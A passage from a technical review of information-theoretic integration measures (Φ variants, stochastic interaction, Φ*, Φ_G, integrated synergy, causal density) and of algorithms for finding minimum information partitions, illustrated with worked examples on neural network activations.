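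With a single latent, the middle term is zero. Suppose that the latent's pooled distribution is exactly standard normal, which makes the last term zero too, and that the encoder's variance is 0.1 for every input. The information about the input is then the pooled entropy minus the entropy that remains once the input is fixed:

½ log(2πe) − ½ log(2πe × 0.1) = ½ log 10 = 1.15 nats

That is the whole KL term. Nothing has been integrated, since there is only one unit.

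With two such latents, the average KL is 2.30 nats whether or not they correlate. If they are independent, all 2.30 nats are information about the input. If their pooled correlation is 0.8, the latents carry 1.79 nats about the input and have a total correlation of 0.51 nats. The logged loss is the same in both cases, so to find the total correlation, an analyst has to sample latent vectors across many inputs and estimate their joint distribution.

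### Why information about the input is infinite without noise

In the one-latent example, cutting the encoder's variance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the information from 1.15 to 2.30 nats. Every further tenfold cut adds another 1.15 nats, so the information goes to infinity as the variance goes to zero. An ordinary network has no such variance, because each input gives one exact activation vector. If the inputs are continuous and the activations vary continuously with them, the mutual information between the two is infinite regardless of how well the network performs.

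Using a finite set of inputs makes the mutual information finite but no more useful. If 10,000 equally likely inputs give 10,000 different activation vectors, the mutual information is log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and an untrained network would usually give the same value.

Researchers get around this by adding noise in their analysis. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, use the standard version, which adds independent Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ² to each of the d latents. The information is then h(Z) − (d/2) log(2πeσ²), where Z is the noisy vector. They treat the noise as an interpretive device, not a property of deployed networks. Because the second term is constant, this can be enough to compare two encoders whose activations are on the same scale. But the value itself is arbitrary because it depends on the analyst's choice of σ². A single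 Gaussian unit with variance 1 carries 1.20 nats about its input if the assumed noise variance is 0.1, and 3.45 nats if it is 0.001. Sorting activations into bins has a similar effect, since halving the width of already narrow bins adds about 0.69 nats per unit.

This choice led to a well-known dispute. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that small networks first gain information about their inputs during training and then gradually lose it. In line with Tishby's information bottleneck theory, they argued that this loss, called compression, is why networks generalise to new data. To get finite values, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the compression came largely from the neurons' activation function, tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs fall into the outermost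 bins and the binned entropy drops. Networks with ReLU neurons, which don't level off at the top, mostly showed no compression and generalised anyway. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added real noise to the neurons, which makes the information well defined, and traced the compression they found to inputs of the same class clustering together. The earlier binned estimates had been measuring this clustering, which is a real change in the network's geometry.

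For a variational autoencoder, the 1.15 nats are meaningful because the noise is part of the network and the decoder has to work from noisy inputs.

### Rescaling activations without changing predictions

Even at a fixed noise level, the score depends on the size of the activations, which the network's behaviour may not determine. Tran (2026), in *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, proves this for an encoder followed by a linear layer. Multiplying every activation by a constant γ and dividing the next layer's weights by γ leaves every prediction unchanged. Tran's covariance-based entropy score sums ½ log(1 + γ²λᵢ/v) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the original covariance matrix, where v is the assumed noise variance, and divides by the number of units, so it approaches zero as γ does.

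For the same two units, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 and v = 0.1, the score before division by the number of units is 2.02 nats. Dividing the activations by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten lowers the score to 0.09 nats without changing what the network computes. An analyst comparing two training checkpoints could easily mistake such a change for compression.

Total correlation, DTC and Ω don't have this problem when the analyst computes them from the raw activations, because rescaling doesn't change R. They do depend on scale if the analyst first adds noise of a fixed size. For the same two units, noise with variance 0.1 lowers the total correlation from 0.51 to 0.38 nats. After the tenfold shrinkage, the same noise lowers it to 0.003 nats. Tran's remedy is to specify the noise as a covariance matrix and transform it together with the activations. Setting the noise as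 a fixed fraction of each unit's variance also removes the dependence on scale, but the analyst still has to choose the fraction.

### Training penalties that fix the score in advance

Some training methods directly change the quantities that these scores measure. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is trained to predict one latent vector from another, such as the next video frame's from the current frame's. It could do this perfectly by giving every frame the same latent vector, so developers add a penalty to prevent this collapse. One such penalty, VICReg, keeps the variance of each latent from falling too low and pushes the covariances between latents towards zero. A newer one, SIGReg, pushes the whole distribution towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction, by penalizing random one-dimensional projections that don't look Gaussian.

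Arnez and Gomez-Villa compare these penalties through a chain of upper bounds on the entropy of the latents:

h(Z) ≤ ½ log det(2πeΣ) ≤ ½ Σₖ log(2πeσₖ²)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents and σₖ² is the variance of latent k. VICReg works with the loosest bound, on the right. The gap between that bound and the middle one is exactly the Gaussian total correlation, so a penalty that closes the gap drives an integration measure to zero.

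If SIGReg fully succeeds, then TC, DTC, Ω and neural complexity are all zero, and the participation ratio equals the number of latents. Rotating the axes doesn't change these values, because an isotropic Gaussian is the same in every basis. VICReg has the same effect on scores computed from correlations, but it can leave nonlinear dependence in place. For example, if one latent is the exclusive-or of two others, the three can still meet VICReg's covariance target perfectly. Arnez and Gomez-Villa also predict that VICReg will leave the variances along different directions far from equal, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this.

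LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns from raw pixels, uses SIGReg as its only protection against collapse. A total correlation near zero in its latents would be a sign that this penalty had worked, but would not be evidence that the network processes its inputs in separate streams. The KL term of a variational autoencoder exerts a weaker pressure of the same kind, because total correlation is one component of that term and tends to fall with it. Anyone who reports one of these scores should therefore state the training loss and the layer on which any penalty acts. Earlier layers are under less direct pressure, so their scores can vary more for other reasons.

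### Interaction and common input look the same

Two Gaussian units, each with variance 1, can have a correlation of 0.8 for different reasons. In one network, neither unit affects the other, but each receives the same input plus its own independent noise. In another network, the second unit takes 0.8 times the value of the first and adds noise with variance 0.36. The joint distribution is identical in both networks, so total correlation is 0.51 nats in both, and no other formula applied to these units' activations could tell the networks apart, however much data was recorded. An experiment could distinguish them, because raising the first unit by 1 would have no effect on the second unit in the first network but would raise it by 0.8 on average in the other.

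The sign of Ω doesn't show whether variables interact either. In *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026) modelled three variables that don't influence one another but respond to a shared noise source. They proved that Ω cannot be negative when each variable's sensitivity to the source is constant, and in one such example it was 0.207 bits. When the sensitivities changed over time, the same non-interacting variables moved from redundancy to synergy. Pérez-Reche concludes more generally that measures of this kind describe how information is distributed across a group but don't identify the mechanism behind it.

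Units in the same layer of a neural network normally have common input. They usually compute in parallel from the layer below, so none of them affects another within one pass, but they can still appear synergistic. For example, two independent units might feed three units in the layer above, where one copies the first input, one copies the second, and one adds both with noise. The three upper units then have the same correlations as the adding example and the same Ω of −0.19 nats.

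Tononi's 2004 version of Φ uses an intervention to exclude correlations caused by common input. *An information integration theory of consciousness* replaces the outputs of one part of the system with independent noise sources and measures how much entropy the other part then shares with it, so any shared entropy must come from causal effects. This procedure would give zero for two halves of a single feed-forward layer, however high the layer's total correlation.

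## Scores from activity over time: the Gaussian versions of Φ

The measures developed from Barrett and Seth's 2011 paper use the order of the samples, which single-layer scores ignore. Most of them compare how well a network's whole state predicts its next state with how well each part predicts its own next state. For Gaussian data, this comparison requires little more than two covariance matrices and some determinants.

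### From activations to time-delayed mutual information

Let X be the state of all the units at one step and Y their state one lag later. The analyst first turns the activation table into pairs of rows, (x, y). Both rows in a pair must come from the same run, because the last state of one run does not lead to the first state of the next.

These pairs give the covariance matrices Σ_X and Σ_Y, which are the same if the data are stationary. They also give the lagged covariance Γ, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between unit i's later value and unit j's earlier value. The conditional covariance is then

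Σ_Y|X = Σ_Y − Γ Σ_X⁻¹ Γᵀ

This matrix describes how much the later state still varies for someone who knows the earlier one. The time-delayed mutual information of the whole system compares the two determinants:

I(X;Y) = ½ log [det Σ_Y / det Σ_Y|X]

For a part, the analyst takes that part's rows and columns from Σ_X, Σ_Y and Γ and applies both formulas again. Taking them from Σ_Y|X would be wrong, because that matrix is already conditioned on the past of the whole system. Software should compute log-determinants directly, because the determinant itself can be too small for a standard 64-bit floating-point number. For 256 units, each with variance 0.01, it is at most 10⁻⁵¹².

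*Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2015) uses a two-unit network as an example. Each unit's next value is 0.4 times its last value, plus 0.4 times the other unit's last value, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise is independent across time steps, but the two units' noise at each step can have a correlation, c.

With c = 0, each unit settles at a variance of 1.89, the covariance between the units is 0.89, and every entry of Γ is 1.11. The determinant of Σ_Y is 1.89² − 0.89² = 2.78. Once both earlier values are known, only the noise remains uncertain, and its covariance matrix has determinant 1. The whole system therefore carries ½ log 2.78 = 0.51 nats of information about its next state. A single unit's variance given its own earlier value is 1.89 − 1.11²/1.89 = 1.24, so it carries ½ log(1.89/1.24) = 0.21 nats about its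 own next value.

### The same calculation as linear regression

The conditional covariance is also the covariance of the errors from a linear regression of Y on X. In the example, predicting a unit from its own past gives a mean squared error of 1.24, and adding the other unit's past reduces this to 1. Barrett and Seth instead predict the past from the present, but for stationary data the scores are the same.

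Conditional covariance matches regression error for any data, but converting errors to information requires Gaussian data. Barrett and Seth's two versions of the measure therefore differ when the data are not Gaussian. Φ_E uses the true entropies, whereas Φ_AR (for "auto-regressive") still puts the regression errors into the Gaussian formula. Φ_AR then measures how much better the whole predicts than its parts do, but only with linear predictions.

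Barrett and Seth tested Φ_AR by replacing the Gaussian noise in nine networks of eight units with exponentially distributed noise of the same variance. The scores barely changed, and they took this as support for using Φ_AR on non-Gaussian data. But the covariances of a linear network depend only on its connections and the covariance of its noise, so Φ_AR could change only through sampling error. The test therefore does not measure how far Φ_AR is from Φ_E when the data are not Gaussian.

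If a trained network's later state is an exact linear function of its earlier one, det Σ_Y|X is zero, so the mutual information is again infinite and Φ_E is undefined. The regression usually leaves some error, though, because new inputs arrive between steps, the analyst has left out some units, or the network computes nonlinear functions that the regression misses. The score depends on all these sources of error, so recording more units can raise the time-delayed mutual information without any change in the network.

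### Whole-minus-sum Φ

The formulas below all assume that the analyst has already divided the units into parts. X_k and Y_k are the earlier and later states of part k. Whole-minus-sum Φ, the quantity that Barrett and Seth call Φ_E, is

Φ = I(X;Y) − Σₖ I(X_k;Y_k)

In the example, this is 0.511 − 2 × 0.212 = 0.086 nats. The formula follows the wording of the 2008 version of IIT most directly. It also gives sensible results for simple networks. In networks of eight units with equally strong connections, Barrett and Seth found scores of 0.032 for a one-way chain, 0.065 for a one-way ring and 0.128 for a two-way ring.

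This version of Φ can be negative, which is a known defect. If two parts are always identical, the whole carries no more information than either part. The formula subtracts that information once for each part, so Φ equals minus the information in one part. Negative integration makes little sense, but Mediano and colleagues note that the score is easier to interpret as net synergy. A positive value means the whole predicts more than the sum of what the parts predict separately. A negative value means redundancy outweighs synergy, though some synergy may still be present.

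### Stochastic interaction

Stochastic interaction uses uncertainty instead of information:

SI = Σₖ h(Y_k | X_k) − h(Y | X)

Stochastic interaction and whole-minus-sum Φ are two forms of the same 2008 measure. They agree under a uniform prior because the parts are then independent at the earlier step. In observed data the parts are usually correlated, and stochastic interaction exceeds whole-minus-sum Φ by the total correlation between the parts at a single moment. This extra term makes stochastic interaction non-negative.

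The two measures behaved alike in Barrett and Seth's simulations, where the units had independent noise. The two-way ring, for example, scored 0.139 on stochastic interaction and 0.128 on whole-minus-sum Φ. But when units share an input, as in the earlier example of an outside signal, stochastic interaction can be positive even if the past doesn't help predict the present. It is the only measure described here that can exceed the time-delayed mutual information.

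Researchers disagree about whether that disqualifies it. Oizumi and colleagues argue that a system cannot integrate more information than it generates. Langer and Ay describe a counterargument by Kanwal and colleagues, who found a system without outside influences in which stochastic interaction exceeds the mutual information. In such a system, all correlation between the later states comes from the earlier states, so stochastic interaction measures only the cross-connections. The mutual information is too low a limit because it takes the correlation between later states as given, even though the cross-connections produce some of it. Langer and Ay accept this point but still favour the limit because of cases like the outside signal.

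Stochastic interaction does not change when someone rescales a unit, though Mediano and colleagues also list it as changing. Multiplying a unit by a constant adds the same amount to the entropy of the part that contains it and to the entropy of the whole, so the change cancels.

### Decoder-based Φ*

Oizumi and colleagues designed Φ* (phi star) to be neither negative nor larger than the time-delayed mutual information. They treat the later state as a message from which a decoder has to recover the earlier state. A decoder with the correct model of the network can extract all of I(X;Y). They compare it with a decoder whose model ignores all influence between parts:

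q(Y|X) = ∏ₖ p(Y_k | X_k)

The information that this second decoder can extract is I*, and Φ* = I(X;Y) − I*. To find I*, the analyst maximises the following expression over a single number, β:

Ĩ(β) = ⟨β log q(Y|X)⟩ − ⟨log ∫ p(x) q(Y|x)^β dx⟩

The angle brackets stand for averages over the data. The exponent β sets how heavily the decoder weights the evidence. If two parts are copies of each other, the false model counts the same evidence twice, and β = ½ corrects this. The decoder then loses no information by ignoring the connection between the parts, so in this case Φ* is zero, while whole-minus-sum Φ is negative.

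Φ* equals the 2008 measure when the earlier states are uniformly distributed, which is a good reason to treat it as the extension of that measure to observed data. But it is harder to interpret because it does not reduce to a sum of entropies. The maximisation is easy for Gaussian data, since Ĩ has a single peak, but the Gaussian formula in the 2015 paper is wrong. Mediano and colleagues derived a corrected formula and checked it by numerical integration, so analysts should check that their software uses it.

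### Geometric Φ_G

Φ_G is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual joint distribution of X and Y to the closest distribution in which no part's past affects another part's future:

Φ_G = min KL(p ‖ q), over all q with q(Y_k | X) = q(Y_k | X_k)

For Gaussian data, this amounts to comparing two regressions. One predicts each part from the past of the whole system. The other predicts each part only from its own past, but allows the errors of different parts to be correlated. Its coefficients minimize the determinant of the joint error covariance. Φ_G is half the log ratio of the two regressions' error covariance determinants. Stochastic interaction makes a similar comparison, but its restricted model requires independent errors, so correlated noise counts as integration, which it does not in Φ_G.

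This measure requires numerical optimisation over many coefficients. Langer and Ay object that the closest q can contain a direct influence of one part's present state on another's, which removing connections from the original network could not produce. The measure may therefore leave out some real cross-influence. Their alternative, Causal Information Integration, adds a hidden common cause to the split model. The resulting score never exceeds the true strength of the cross-connections, but it can underestimate that strength when no common cause exists.

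Readers should also check which formula a paper's symbol refers to. Langer and Ay call the measure above Φ_CIS and use Φ_G for a different one, whose split model fixes a direct link between the parts' later states.

### Integrated synergy ψ

Integrated synergy, ψ, measures the information about the system's future that no part provides without the others. Virgil Griffith proposed it in 2014 as a more principled replacement for whole-minus-sum Φ, since synergy should never be negative. Calculating it requires a definition of redundancy, on which researchers do not agree. Mediano and colleagues use minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy to the smallest amount that any one source has about the target. For two parts, this gives

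ψ = I(X;Y) − maxₖ I(X_k;Y)

The second term is the information that the more informative part provides about the whole system's next state, so ψ is the extra information from adding the other part.

With this rule, ψ can be large when nothing interacts. Suppose two independent units each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own next value. Each unit carries 0.83 nats about its own future and none about the other's. The pair together carries 1.66 nats and either unit alone carries 0.83, so ψ is the difference, 0.83 nats. Whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction, Φ*, Φ_G and causal density are all zero for this pair.

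ψ also depends on the direction of time. If one unit adds up both units' last values with weights of 0.4 plus noise, while the other produces only fresh noise, ψ is 0.074 nats. If the analyst plays the recording backwards, it is zero, because the adding unit alone then carries all the information.

### Causal density

Causal density does not compare a whole with its parts. It averages the influence of each part on each other part. The usual measure of influence is transfer entropy, the information that part j's past adds about part k's next state for someone who already knows the past of every other part, including k:

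CD = Σ I(X_j ; Y_k | X₋ⱼ) / [r(r − 1)], summed over all ordered pairs of different parts

Here r is the number of parts and X₋ⱼ is the past of every part except j. For Gaussian data, each term is half the log of the ratio between the regression error without part j as a predictor and the error with it. Causal density is never negative and never exceeds the time-delayed mutual information. It is zero when the parts don't affect one another, and also when they are all copies, because the past of one part then adds no information to the past of the others.

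That last property is a problem if some units are duplicates. If two identical neurons both drive a third, the transfer entropy from each to the third is zero, because each is redundant given the other. The average also shrinks as the table grows. In the two-unit example with c = 0, causal density is 0.106 nats. Adding two units that are connected to nothing raises the number of ordered pairs from 2 to 12 and lowers the score to 0.018 nats.

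### The two-unit network in full

The table gives every measure, in nats, for the two-unit network at three levels of noise correlation. It also includes Φ_R, which adds the doubly counted redundancy back to whole-minus-sum Φ, again using the MMI rule.

| Quantity | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-delayed mutual information, whole | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Time-delayed mutual information, sum of the two units | 0.425 | 0.714 | 0.958 |
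| Mutual information between the units at one moment | 0.125 | 0.480 | 1.309 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.086 | −0.203 | −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.211 | 0.277 | 0.861 |
| Φ_R | 0.298 | 0.154 | 0.032 |
| Integrated synergy ψ | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Decoder-based Φ* | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Geometric Φ_G | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

The connections and the total are the same in every column. The difference between the two units is pure noise at every step, so only their sum carries information about the future. The sum's next value is 0.8 times its last value plus noise, which gives −½ log(1 − 0.8²) = 0.511 nats. Raising c increases the noise in the sum, but the sum's variance grows in the same proportion, so the total doesn't change.

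Whole-minus-sum Φ falls because each unit's past becomes a better predictor of its own next value. When the units' noise is correlated, their values are similar, so a unit's own past can substitute for the other's past in predicting that value. The correlation between a unit's current and next values rises from 0.59 to 0.79. Both units then carry mostly the same information about the future, and the formula subtracts this shared information twice. The score becomes negative at a noise correlation of about 0.15.

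As the noise correlation c increases, stochastic interaction dips slightly and then rises. For two units, it is the sum of the transfer entropy in each direction and a term for correlated noise, −½ log(1 − c²). With c = 0, each transfer entropy is 0.106 nats and the noise term is zero, so the total of 0.211 comes entirely from the connections. With c = 0.9, each transfer entropy falls to 0.015 and the noise term is 0.830, so almost all of the apparent integration comes from outside the network.

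Φ_R corrects the double subtraction. At c = 0.9, each unit's past carries 0.479 nats about either unit's next value, and adding this to −0.447 gives 0.032. Φ_R keeps falling as c approaches 1, because the units become copies of each other and together carry less and less information beyond what either carries alone.

Stochastic interaction includes the correlation that the shared noise creates. Whole-minus-sum Φ penalises the resulting redundancy, and Φ_R removes that penalty but still falls as the units become interchangeable. Φ_G stays at 0.206 in this Gaussian example because its restricted model allows correlated noise. Mediano and colleagues report that a reviewer told them Φ_G does fall with noise correlation in discrete systems.

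### How six measures compare on larger networks

Mediano and colleagues compared all of these measures except Φ_R on linear networks with Gaussian noise. They calculated the covariances directly from the connections, so there was no sampling error. For each measure, they used the division into equal halves that gave the lowest score. Eight units can be divided into equal halves in 35 ways.

They judged each measure partly by whether it reflected dynamical complexity, the combination of integration and differentiation that inspired IIT. In the two-unit network, they expected a good measure to approach zero as the units became copies of each other. Only ψ, Φ* and causal density did so.

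The pattern was weaker in an eight-unit network that Barrett and Seth had optimised for high whole-minus-sum Φ. Stochastic interaction still grew without limit as the noise correlation approached 1, but whole-minus-sum Φ no longer became negative, and Φ* and causal density fell less steeply. Φ_G rose slightly, as did ψ, which had fallen in the two-unit network.

They then ranked six networks of eight units each, all with independent noise and the same overall coupling strength. The networks were a one-way ring, a two-way ring, a small-world network (a ring with two long-range shortcuts), a fully connected network and two optimised ones. The one-way ring and one of the optimised networks took the top two places on every integration measure, and the fully connected network came last. Whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ* gave identical rankings, as did stochastic interaction and causal density. The rankings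 from Φ_G, ψ and the time-delayed mutual information of the whole network also matched one another.

If Φ_G and ψ rank networks exactly as the total does, the ranking alone is no evidence that they capture anything beyond how predictable each network is. The rankings also depend on coupling strength. At the lower strength Barrett and Seth had used, the optimised networks scored above the ring on whole-minus-sum Φ. The measures do not track complex wiring either. The one-way ring came last on an index of small-world structure but first or second on every integration measure.

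Finally, Mediano and colleagues generated random networks with varying numbers of connections and varying noise correlation. They plotted each score against the average correlation between units, reasoning that a measure of dynamical complexity should be highest when that correlation is intermediate. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density did peak there, while stochastic interaction mostly rose with average correlation and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell. Yet when they raised the noise correlation with the density of connections held fixed, ψ and causal density decreased, as they had in the two-unit network, but Φ* increased instead of decreasing.

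They concluded that ψ, Φ* and causal density are the most promising, and called the behaviour of whole-minus-sum Φ erratic. The case for ψ is the weakest of the three, because all six ranked networks are connected and the comparison therefore could not show that ψ gives high scores to parts that never interact. The comparison also covers only linear networks with at most eight units, and the paper acknowledges that a peak at intermediate correlation is a necessary but not sufficient sign of complexity.

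### Hundreds of possible measures

These six are a small sample of the possible measures. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Max Tegmark classifies measures by three choices. He lists five ways to approximate the system as two parts that do not affect each other, 12 options for which probability distributions to compare, and seven ways to measure the difference between them, for a total of 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties leaves only a handful, some of which are identical. The scheme includes stochastic interaction but not ψ or Φ_G, so the 420 combinations do not cover every possible measure.

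Tegmark's table of properties marks whole-minus-sum Φ as failing two of the major requirements, because it can be negative and can be nonzero even when the parts do not affect each other. The table also shows that measures differ when influence runs in only one direction. Suppose one unit is pure noise and the other is 0.4 times the first unit's last value plus its own noise. Whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction are then both 0.074 nats, but IIT's φ is zero because the second unit does not affect the first. Neither score therefore reliably indicates whether φ is zero, even in a two-unit system.

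### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should depend on the analyst's question and on the source of the correlations in the data. Stochastic interaction is a good measure of influence between parts if the analyst has recorded every common input and included it in the regressions. Activations from a language model rarely meet this condition, because the units respond to the same text. Φ_G and Φ* are then safer, although neither removes the effect of an unrecorded input that persists from one step to the next. Whole-minus-sum Φ shows only whether synergy outweighs redundancy, and a negative value means that redundancy is larger. Causal density suits small sets of units without near-duplicates.

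For Gaussian data and a fixed division, whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction, ψ and causal density need only a few determinants. Φ* also needs a search over one number, and Φ_G needs a full optimisation. For continuous data that are far from Gaussian, Mediano and colleagues point to nearest-neighbour methods for whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction and causal density, but they knew of no estimator for ψ, Φ* or Φ_G at the time.

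Any one of these scores is weak evidence on its own, because another could easily support a different conclusion. Two training checkpoints could differ only as the outer columns of the table do, with a noise correlation of 0 in the earlier one and 0.9 in the later one. A researcher could then report that integration had quadrupled (stochastic interaction), fallen by 89% (Φ_R) or not changed (Φ_G). All three results would be correctly calculated from the same activations.

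A paper should therefore report at least the time-delayed mutual information of the whole, the same quantity for each part, and the total correlation between the parts at a single moment. Readers can calculate whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction from these three, and can see whether a change came from better prediction by the whole, more redundancy between the parts, or stronger correlation at each step. If the paper also reports Φ* or Φ_G, readers can check whether the result holds for a measure that is never negative and never exceeds the time-delayed mutual information of the whole.

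## Dividing a large system into parts

The result of any formula that compares a whole with its parts depends on how the analyst divides the system. Suppose a network consists of two unconnected copies of the two-unit network above, each with uncorrelated noise. If each copy counts as one part, stochastic interaction is zero, as it should be, because the copies never interact. If each part instead contains one unit from each copy, stochastic interaction is 0.42 nats, all of it from connections inside the copies.

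The usual solution is to find the division that loses the least information, called the minimum information partition, and report the score across it. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, compare this to judging a chain by its weakest link. If some division loses no information, the network is two separate systems and its score should be zero.

This rule makes the score very sensitive to which units are in the table. A single unit independent of all the others brings the minimum to zero, however strongly the others interact. IIT avoids this by also requiring a search for the set of units with the highest φ. However, *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017) notes that this second search also takes exponential time. Analysts who skip it should at least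 remove isolated units and say which ones they removed.

### How many divisions there are

A system of d units can be divided into two parts in 2ᵈ⁻¹ − 1 ways. Each unit can go on either side, which gives 2ᵈ assignments, but swapping the sides gives the same division, and one division leaves a side empty. There are 511 divisions for 10 units and 524,287 for 20. The 64 latent dimensions in Pigozzi and Levin's agents have about 9 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 290,000 years to try at a million per second. Mediano and colleagues considered only equal halves for eight units, but doing the same for 64 would still leave about 9 × 10¹⁷ divisions.

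Allowing more than two parts makes the number of divisions grow even faster, to over 100,000 for 10 units. Considering more than two parts is unnecessary for stochastic interaction and Φ_G, because splitting a part further can never lower those scores. Further splitting can lower whole-minus-sum Φ, however. For example, if three identical units each carry 0.5 nats about their own future, every two-way division scores −0.5 and the three-way division scores −1.

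### Normalisation

The division that loses the least information often cuts off a single unit. For example, ten units with variance 1 might form two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between units in the same group and 0.15 between units in different groups. If the loss is the mutual information between the two sides at a single moment, separating the groups loses 0.095 nats. Cutting off any one unit loses only 0.063 nats, because it separates 9 pairs instead of 25.

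Normalisation corrects for this by dividing the loss by a number that depends on the sizes of the parts. The 2008 version of IIT divides by the entropy of the part with the lower entropy. This is 1.42 nats for a single unit and 6.94 for a group of five, so the normalised losses are 0.044 for cutting off a unit and 0.014 for separating the groups. The search now selects the cut between the groups, but the analyst reports the loss before normalisation, 0.095 nats. Because the search compares normalised losses and the score is an unnormalised loss, the score can jump when a small change in the data switches the cut.

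Normalising by entropy works poorly for continuous activations because their entropy can be negative, as Kitazono and colleagues point out. Dividing every activation in the example by ten lowers the entropy of a single unit to −0.88 nats. The normalised losses are then negative, and if two cuts have the same entropy, the one that loses more information gets the lower value. IIT 4.0 instead uses the number of connections that could be severed, which is always positive.

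Researchers disagree about whether to normalise. Toker and Sommer do so because cutting one electrode off from the rest of a brain recording usually means little functionally. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network*, object that the choice of normalisation then influences the value of Φ. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, argues that the answer depends on the purpose. Normalisation is wrong for testing whether a system is irreducible to any possible parts, because that test has to allow lopsided cuts. Other methods are faster for finding a system's natural divisions, or modules. Reporting the score with and without normalisation shows how much this choice affects the result.

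### Queyranne's algorithm

For some measures, an algorithm that Maurice Queyranne published in 1998 finds the exact minimum without trying every division. It requires the loss to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the two sides changes nothing, and submodular. A function f of a set of units is submodular if

f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {u}) − f(T)

whenever T contains all of S and u is in neither. In other words, adding a unit to a larger set raises f by no more than adding it to a smaller one. Entropy has this property, because a new unit adds less uncertainty when more of the others are already known. Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, use this to prove that the mutual information between the two sides is submodular too. With this loss, the algorithm works as follows:

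1. Start a list with any unit. Keep adding the unit that has the most mutual information with the units already on the list, until every unit is on it.
2. Call the last two units t and u, with u the very last. Of all the divisions that separate t from u, the one that cuts off u alone loses the least. Record it as a candidate.
3. Any better division must keep t and u together, so merge them into one unit and return to step 1.
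4. When everything has merged into one unit, choose the candidate with the smallest loss.

Suppose units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do units 3 and 4, and the two pairs are independent. Starting from unit 1, the list becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. The first candidate cuts off unit 4 and loses 0.51 nats. The algorithm then merges units 3 and 4. The next list is 1, 2, {3, 4}, so the second candidate separates the two pairs and loses nothing. The third cuts off unit 1 and loses 0.51 nats. The algorithm finds the division with the smallest loss after checking three of the seven possible divisions.

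The number of evaluations the algorithm needs grows with the cube of the number of units. Hidaka and Oizumi confirmed that its results matched those of exhaustive search for up to 16 units. For 40 units, the algorithm took 1 second, while exhaustive search would take an estimated 123 days. For 1,000 units, the algorithm took 2.7 hours.

Stochastic interaction and Φ_G are not submodular, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Kitazono and colleagues tested the algorithm on both measures using simulated networks of 14 units. The algorithm found the true minimum every time for stochastic interaction. For Φ_G, it succeeded every time in networks without modules and 97% of the time in networks made of two unconnected blocks. In the failures, the score was only slightly too high, but the algorithm had cut off one unit instead of separating the blocks. Based on the study's fitted curves, a search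 over 64 units would take about 50 seconds for stochastic interaction and 6.5 hours for Φ_G.

Normalised measures are not submodular, even when the measure is mutual information. When Toker and Sommer used the algorithm to minimise normalised Φ_G, it found the true minimum in only 3 of 100 simulated networks. The *Practical PHI Toolbox* provides MATLAB code for the algorithm and several of the measures. Both papers on the algorithm omit the factor of ½ from the Gaussian formula for mutual information, which doubles the score but doesn't affect which division is chosen.

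### Random search

Another method, replica exchange Monte Carlo, works for any measure, normalised or not. It starts from a random division and repeatedly proposes moving one unit to the other side. It always accepts a move that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises it by ΔΦ with probability exp(−βΔΦ). The search explores widely when β is small and settles into the nearest minimum when β is large. The method runs several searches with different values of β and occasionally swaps their divisions, which helps them escape poor minima.

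Kitazono and colleagues compared the random search with Queyranne's algorithm on 15 recordings from 64 electrodes on a monkey's brain, using stochastic interaction as the measure. Both methods found the same division every time, but the random search needed about 608,000 evaluations on average to converge, while Queyranne's algorithm needed 87,423. The random search usually found the answer after about 16,000 evaluations, but there was no way to tell at the time.

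### Spectral division

Spectral methods divide the system by cutting a graph. The graph links each pair of units with a weight wᵢⱼ that reflects how strongly they depend on each other. Its Laplacian matrix has each unit's total weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else. The eigenvector for the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, gives each unit a number vᵢ. Among all vectors of length 1 whose entries sum to zero, it minimises Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)², so strongly linked units get similar numbers. The sign of each unit's number determines which of the two parts it belongs to.

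Toker and Sommer use a related method that clusters units by the Laplacian's eigenvectors. They build many graphs from one correlation matrix by varying how they convert correlations to weights and which weak links they drop. This gives 2,189 candidate divisions, from which they choose the one with the lowest normalised Φ_G. The true minimum may not be among them, but the number of candidates does not grow with the size of the network.

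They found the exact minimum in 95 of 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 units, but in only 113 of 224 sets of 14 electrodes from two monkeys. For larger networks, they created a known answer by cutting simulated networks in half. They compared divisions using the Rand index, the share of pairs of units that two divisions either both keep together or both separate. The index exceeded 0.8 in 37 of 40 networks with 50 units, but in only 10 of 40 with 300 units. The normalised scores were still within 0.001 bits of the correct value on average. Very different divisions can evidently have almost the same score, so the score is more trustworthy than the division.

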